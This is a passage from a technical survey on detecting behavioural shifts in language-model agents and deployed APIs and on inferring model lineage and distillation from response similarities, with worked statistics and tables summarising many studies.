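For a test on real data, Bridgeford and Helm built agents that imitate 99 members of the US Congress. Each agent used the same model, Ministral 8B, with access to a different politician's tweets. For every question, the system retrieved the two most relevant tweets posted up to a given date and told the model to answer as that politician. They did this for 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, with 25 replicates per question. Each joint map had 1,386 points, one for each agent at each date, based on about 3.5 million responses.

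They used three sets of 100 questions, one each about public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate. If the agents' responses reflected the Covid-19 pandemic, the largest movements on the public health questions should come soon after it began. The other two sets would show how much the agents drifted for unrelated reasons.

Agents moved on all three sets of questions, but the timing differed. On public health, the four intervals with the strongest evidence of change were the four in the first two years of the pandemic. The researchers also ranked all 13 intervals by average movement and compared this order with how close each interval was to April 2021, the middle of those two years:

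| Questions | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The contrast with candy is convincing, but the contrast with general politics is not, because with 13 intervals tau has a standard error of about 0.2, more than the difference between 0.51 and 0.34. The group test gave similar results to the individual tests, and four embedding functions ranked the intervals almost identically (correlations above 0.99).

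The base model never changed, so any real movement likely came from the retrieved tweets. An agent can move because its politician has started to discuss a topic, even if the politician's opinion hasn't changed. For example, a question about quarantine may have retrieved a largely unrelated tweet before 2020, but could retrieve one about social distancing in April 2020.

Individual detections may also be false alarms. With 1,287 tests (99 agents over 13 intervals), a false-alarm rate of 5 to 10% could produce about 64 to 129 detections even if no agent had changed.

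### Agents that learn from one another

Unlike the digital politicians, the models in *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models*, the 2024 paper that introduced the DKPS, asked one another questions and trained on the answers. Helm and colleagues changed which models could communicate with each other, and report that the models' movements on the map were correlated with those changes.

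Other work also finds that network structure matters. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulated two groups of 20 language-model agents that began with opposite opinions. It varied the number of links within each group while keeping links between the groups equally common. Polarization declined along different paths in the three settings tested, although a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicts no effect on average. Each setting used only one random network, so some of the difference may come from the particular networks.

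In the 2026 paper on control charts, Helm and colleagues studied five agents based on GPT-4o-mini. Each began with the answers to a different share of 50 questions and could learn the rest only by asking the others. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. The researchers compared two kinds of memory:

- **Agents that kept their first answer** soon settled into fixed positions on the map. Their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.
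- **Agents that favoured recent answers** kept moving and stayed much more accurate.

Stable positions can therefore mean that a group has settled on outdated answers.

When agents are supposed to learn, a test for any change will keep raising alarms. A control chart instead computes the mean and standard deviation of the system's position over a baseline period, and raises an alarm when a new position is more than, say, three standard deviations from the mean. With a fixed baseline of rounds 100 to 300, ordinary learning caused repeated false alarms. A moving baseline of the latest 200 rounds avoided most of them. But any lasting change, including a harmful one, gradually becomes part of a moving baseline, so a slow enough drift may never cause an alarm.

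### Monitoring deployed APIs

Customers usually expect a deployed model to stay the same, so a fixed baseline is the natural choice. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use one in their system, Stability Monitor. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests to an endpoint, embeds the responses, and computes their energy distance from the baseline responses. A permutation test turns the distance into a p-value. Hourly tests at the 5% level would produce more than one false alarm a day, so the system accumulates evidence over successive tests before it declares a change and starts a new baseline.

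Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they hosted themselves. The system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and a switch to 8-bit weights at the next hourly measurement. It needed 18 measurements to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The 8-bit result comes from one Qwen model, and earlier audits had trouble detecting 8-bit versions of other models.

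The team also followed one open-weight model, Kimi K2, at several providers. In November 2025, almost every measurement at DeepInfra counted as a change, while none did at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. Such constant changes are more likely to come from an endpoint that always varies, perhaps because it sends requests to different machines, than from a long series of updates. Classical scaling could turn Stability Monitor's table of distances between providers into a map, though Stability Monitor doesn't draw one itself.

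Two other studies used specialized queries instead of general ones to increase sensitivity and lower cost. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the response's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned token probabilities.

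Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by searching for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the near-tie and make one of the two responses disappear. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

The researchers chose such a prompt because small changes in the model have large effects on its responses, so a large shift is weak evidence of how much the model has changed overall. These methods are useful for detecting a change with few queries, but measuring its size requires a broader query set.

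### Finding the cause

A significant shift is evidence against sampling noise, but it doesn't identify the cause. New weights, an edited system prompt, different documents and different hardware can all move a model on the map. Chauvin and colleagues mention three cases in 2025 in which altered system prompts changed how Grok behaved on X. In the same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

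Someone who controls an agent can test the possible causes of a shift one at a time. If today's model returns to its old position when given last month's documents, the new documents explain the shift. A customer who uses an open-weight model through an API can send the same queries to a private copy with fixed settings. If only the API's responses have shifted, the provider changed something, possibly the weights.

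Outsiders usually need information from the provider to learn what changed in a closed model. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the eight changes in the 23-day study matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. But when Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

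## What the distances reveal about model families

Developers often disclose little about where a model came from or how it has changed. They may fine-tune, merge or compress existing models without naming them in the new model's documentation. If new models respond like their parents, the distances between models should reveal the family tree.

Several groups have tested this idea with different kinds of evidence. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compare the words with which models continue a text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares the probabilities that models assign to fixed passages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, embed whole responses, much as the DKPS does. *TokenPrint* compares the tokens that each model ranks highest, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, compare wrong answers to multiple-choice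 questions. The methods need different levels of access, and the researchers had different ways of knowing which models were really related:

| Method | Access needed | Basis of comparison | Models | Source of true lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyloLM | Text | Next tokens after 128 unfinished texts | 111 open, 45 closed | Creators' disclosures |
| Log-likelihood map | Token probabilities | Probabilities of 10,000 passages | 1,018 | Model type only |
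| LLM DNA | Text | Embedded responses to 600 prompts | 305 | Hugging Face's records |
| TokenPrint | Weights, or top-ranked tokens | Likeliest next tokens for 250 prompts | 32 | Published training histories |
| Stemma | Token probabilities for the source, text for the suspect | Shared wrong answers | 56 | Seven groups of public models |

### Family trees from next words

Yax and colleagues borrow a method from genetics, where researchers compare populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs. In place of a gene they use a context, a line of text cut off after 20 to 100 characters. In place of a variant they use the token with which a model continues it. They sample each model 32 times on each of 128 contexts. If *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is the share of samples in which the first model continues context *g* with token *a*, the similarity of two models is

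*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² · Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

where the sums run over all contexts and tokens. This is the cosine similarity of two long lists of frequencies, and the distance is −log *S*. If two models have different tokenizers, the method compares the first four characters instead, so "Biden" counts as "Bide" whether a model writes it as one token or two.

Sampling noise makes models look further apart here too. Suppose two samples from the same model match 30% of the time. Two copies of that model should have a similarity of 1, but the estimate is about 0.30 with one sample per context, 0.77 with eight and 0.93 with 32. Yax and colleagues chose 32 partly because fewer samples made every model look different from all the others.

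They turn the distances into a tree by neighbour joining, which corrects for models that are far from everything. Suppose models A and B share one parent, C and D share another, and B and D have had much more further training than their siblings:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The closest pair is A and C, which are not siblings. Neighbour joining instead picks the pair with the lowest value of (*n* − 2)*d*ᵢⱼ − *R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ, where *n* is the number of models and *R*ᵢ is the sum of row *i*. This value is −24 for the two sibling pairs (A and B, C and D) and −22 for every other pair, so the method groups the siblings correctly.

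Yax and colleagues tested the method on nine models from the Mistral family whose creators had disclosed their history. Five of these had no descendants in the set, and the tree computed from those five matched the true one. Five models have 105 possible rooted trees, so the match is unlikely to be luck. When the contexts came from computer code instead of mathematics, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place.

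In the larger collection, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon models were mixed together, even though none of those three families descends from another. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so shared training data probably explains the mixing.

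The tree also places Mistral 7B at the tip of a branch, like its descendants, because neighbour joining assumes that common ancestors are extinct. Most closed models needed a separate tree because chat APIs add hidden text around the prompt, so the models no longer continue the intended context.

### Probabilities of fixed passages

The log-likelihood method records the log-probability ℓᵢ(*x*) that each model *i* assigns to each passage *x*, so it requires no generated text. Two models are close if the difference ℓᵢ(*x*) − ℓⱼ(*x*) varies little across passages. Half the variance of this difference approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The approximation assumes that both models describe the source of the passages well.

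Models of the same type tend to cluster on the resulting map. But every model has a nearest neighbour, even if none of its relatives are in the collection. The ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B are all within 0.33 bits per byte of text, and nine have Llama 3 in their names. The ten nearest neighbours of Google's CodeGemma 2B are all from other developers and are 2.5 to 4.9 bits per byte away. All ten are models for writing code, which probably explains why they are the nearest.

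A short distance can also wrongly suggest that one model was derived from another. DeepSeek's 7B base model is 0.19 bits per byte from the company's 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. That is about the distance between Llama 3 8B and several of its fine-tuned versions. The two DeepSeek models have different architectures, so similar training data is a more likely explanation than inherited weights.

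### Embedded responses from 305 models

LLM DNA is the closest of these methods to the DKPS. Wu and colleagues collect one response per prompt, embed the responses and join the vectors end to end. They then multiply the result by a fixed random matrix instead of using multidimensional scaling. This reduces it to 128 numbers while roughly preserving distances. Because the matrix is fixed, adding a new model doesn't change the positions of the existing ones.

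Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, records the parents of many models. Wu and colleagues took 83 related pairs from these records and added 83 random pairs as unrelated examples. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The AUC was between 0.979 and 0.992 for three embedding functions, compared with 0.788 for a classifier based on PhyloLM.

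This test is easy with random pairs because the two models usually come from different developers. Among models with the same tokenizer, the best AUC fell to 0.960. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 10% of unrelated pairs in the random test and about 30% in the same-tokenizer test. Even a 10% rate would produce thousands of false positives among the 46,360 pairs that 305 models can form.

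Wu and colleagues attribute many of the apparent false alarms to gaps in Hugging Face's records. Eight of the 15 examples they list pair a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model. Whether such models count as related depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related only if one derives from the other, and they use Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B as their example of an unrelated pair. Three of the 15 pairs, including Falcon 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, have no apparent connection.

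The method also worked with prompts made of 100 random words (AUC 0.987). Such prompts have no right answers, so agreement about facts can't explain this result.

The distance is a weak indicator of how much further training a descendant has had. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten mathematics examples, the resulting model was 0.69 from the original. Using 10,000 examples raised the distance only to 0.80. Much of the 0.69 may be sampling noise, since each model gave one response per prompt at temperature 0.7.

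### Shared data without shared weights

*TokenPrint* provides a scale for interpreting similarity scores. For each prompt, it lists the 20 tokens that a model ranks highest as the continuation. The overlap between two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with ten tokens in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. It then subtracts the overlap found between lists for different prompts, because that overlap reflects common words and shared vocabulary.

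The main version reads the tokens from a late layer of the network and therefore needs the weights. A version that used only the top five tokens at the output separated lineages about as well. The average scores for the main version were:

| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
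| Different sizes within one lineage | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The pairs in the first row are Pythia models of different sizes. None was derived from another, yet they were as similar as fine-tuned models and their bases. There are only three pairs, but other models trained on the same text collection, the Pile, gave similar results. RWKV, which has a different architecture and comes from a different organisation, had a corrected overlap of 0.43 with Pythia at the output. Pythia models had the same overlap with one another, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship.

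A very high overlap is better evidence of shared weights. Before correction, two base models had overlaps of 0.76 and 0.81 with their instruction-tuned versions, while no pair of Pythia models in the table had an overlap above 0.51. But further training can lower the overlap into the ambiguous range. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on responses from its R1 model had an overlap of 0.29 with the base model.

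This model was one of five R1-trained models whose base models the researchers tried to identify among 33 candidates. The true base ranked first once and second four times, usually behind a close relative such as its instruction-tuned version. When the researchers removed the true base and its closest relatives from the list, the top candidate led the next by less than 1% in four of the five cases. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the true base is not on the list.

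The researchers also shuffled the lineage labels of the 32 models 10,000 times and found that models of the same lineage were closer than chance would explain (*p* < 0.0001). This result applies to the collection as a whole and does not show that the similarity of any particular pair is significant.

### Families that overlap

Commercial chat models from different developers can give very similar responses. Jiang and colleagues compared models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and found that the average embedding similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with a version of GPT-4o. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

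OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen API models tended to resemble even models outside their families. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest shared data or training on other models' responses. Sampling bias could also contribute, because it makes models with more varied responses look further from the rest. For example, if the average responses of two models have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the average similarity between their individual responses is 0.69 when both average vectors have length 0.85, and 0.86 when both have length 0.95.

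McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) also found small differences between developers in *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 90 statistics exam questions to 15 models from four developers and compared the explanations by the words they used, with more weight on rare words. The average similarity was 0.509 between models from the same developer and 0.481 between models from different developers, a difference of 0.029 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.037).

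That average hides large differences between developers:

| Developers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Anthropic with Anthropic | 0.614 |
| Anthropic with Google | 0.533 |
| OpenAI with OpenAI | 0.511 |
| Anthropic with OpenAI | 0.511 |
| Google with Google | 0.491 |
| xAI with xAI | 0.414 |

The three xAI models were less similar to one another than the models of any two different developers were on average. The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. The difference between same-developer and different-developer pairs could easily change with other models, since 15 of the 24 same-developer pairs are from OpenAI. A shared developer is also weak evidence that one model descends from another, because a company may train each generation from scratch.

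System prompts blur family differences further. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* uses 288,000 responses from Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models on eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote an original prompt, a paraphrased clone and an unrelated prompt for another task in the same field. Which prompt a model had explained 24.4% of the variation in response similarity on average, from 1.7% on general knowledge questions to 42.9% on mathematics problems. (These figures exclude one benchmark that loaded the wrong data.)

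The AUC for recognising a clone was 0.876 when both prompts ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. Changing the base model therefore weakens the prompt's effect without removing it. The study does not establish whether the prompt or the base model matters more. That would require comparing the distance between different models with the same prompt to the distance between copies of one model with different prompts.

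For short answers, a style instruction can matter more than the rest of the prompt. On one classification task, adding a sentence asking for a formal academic tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than chance. A map of model families should therefore use the same system prompt for every model where the API allows it.

### Telling the causes apart

Two models can be close for at least five reasons, and a single distance does not distinguish between them. Additional comparisons can help:

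| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shared weights | Near-identical rankings of tokens, or a direct comparison of the weights |
| Distillation (training on another model's responses) | The student moved towards the teacher between one version and the next |
| Shared training data | Other models trained on the same data are equally close |
| Similar post-training | The chat versions are close, but their base versions are not |
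| Convergence on right answers | The closeness disappears on questions that have no right answer or that the source model gets wrong |

The last cause is the easiest to rule out. Stemma rules it out by using only questions that the source model answers incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues also require the source to choose the same wrong option regardless of option order, and to prefer it by a wide margin. They then favour questions on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. The score is the share of the suspect's answers that match the source's.

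In one example with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version matched it on 32 of 40 random questions, and Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched it on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones.

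Models that aren't related by descent can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same faulty web pages. Checking against an unrelated model reduces the risk of mistaking these shared mistakes for evidence of descent, but only if that model learned from similar data.

Checkpoints from early in training also suggest that correct answers are not the main cause of the overlap between models. *TokenPrint* found a corrected overlap of 0.25 between two Pythia models after 0.7% of their training, when the correct answer was among their 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of factual prompts.

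Similar post-training is harder to identify as the reason two models are close, because developers of closed models rarely release the base versions needed for the comparison. Even if the base versions are far apart and the chat versions are close, distillation could also explain the similarity.

### Detecting distillation

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that training Qwen and Llama students on their teachers' responses made them more similar to their teachers, but classifiers could still tell the students from the teachers. A student may also remain closer to its base model than to its teacher. For example, the R1-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was closest to other Llama models, even though four Qwen models on the list had the same teacher.

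Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore measure how the student has changed. Their method needs an earlier version of the student and the token probabilities of both versions. For each candidate teacher, it computes

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student,

where the loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the teacher's responses. Suppose the student has a loss of 1.2 on teacher A's responses and 1.0 on teacher B's, while the earlier version had losses of 1.6 and 1.1. The student finds B's text easier to predict, but it has improved by 0.4 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher.

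They tested this on 19 students that they had trained on the responses of three known teachers. With four candidates per student, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The methods identified the true teacher at these rates:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Embedding similarity, relative to earlier version | 50% | 67% | 0% |
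| Student's loss | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Student's loss, relative to earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Embedding similarity may have favoured the Llama teacher whichever model was the actual teacher, which would explain why the method scored perfectly in one column and failed in the others. Subtracting the earlier version's similarity did not fix this. A map of embedded responses is therefore a poor way to tell which model taught another, at least for students trained on mathematics problems like these.

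Real cases are less clear, since a student may have several teachers and the teachers may have been distilled from one another. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1. One coauthor works at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in detecting distillation.

A watermark gives more specific evidence, because unrelated training data is unlikely to contain a provider's secret statistical pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a detector that needs only text from the suspect model. It computes how training a fixed model on that text would change its weights, then checks whether this change is more similar to the one produced by the teacher's watermarked text than to those produced by text with decoy watermarks. Further training of the suspect on clean data weakens the signal. The method works only if the teacher used a watermark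 from the start, and a positive result wouldn't show whether the developer queried the teacher directly or collected its responses from the web.

### False positives in claims of copying

The false-positive rate that a claim of copying needs depends, as with hidden properties, on how common true cases are. Suppose a model's owner uses a test with Stemma's reported rates, which detects 87.8% of descendants and flags 1% of other models:

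| Share of suspects that are descendants | Share of flagged models that are descendants |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

The first row resembles a search through a public collection, and the last resembles a dispute in which other evidence already points to one company. For 95% of flagged models to be descendants in the first case, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent comparisons of unrelated models, even if none produced a false positive. Stemma's rate of 1% is only a rough estimate, because 1% of its 770 pairs is fewer than eight and the pairs reuse the same 56 models.

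*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) controls false positives by comparing the suspect model with unrelated control models as well as with the alleged parent. The method classifies the suspect as a descendant only if it is significantly closer to the parent than to every control. Because each control adds a test, the method uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall significance level of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

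The choice of controls determines what a significant result means. Suppose the alleged parent is a Pythia model and the suspect is Cerebras-GPT. Both were trained on the Pile, so using Llama models as controls would make shared data look like descent. A claim of copying needs controls that match the alleged parent in training data, release date and post-training. Such controls may not exist for closed models.

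Another option is to train the controls. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train one group of models on the teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers. They measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning and use the scores to calculate a p-value for the suspect. In a small test with a Qwen teacher and Llama suspects, they detected every distilled model at the 2% significance level. Ranking the suspect among independently trained models would require at least 49 of them to reach that level and 999 to reach 0.1%.

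These error rates apply when the suspect's developer isn't trying to evade the test. Wu and colleagues warn that someone who knows the prompts could train a copied model to respond differently to them while otherwise behaving like the original. They suggest keeping the prompts secret or drawing new ones for each test.
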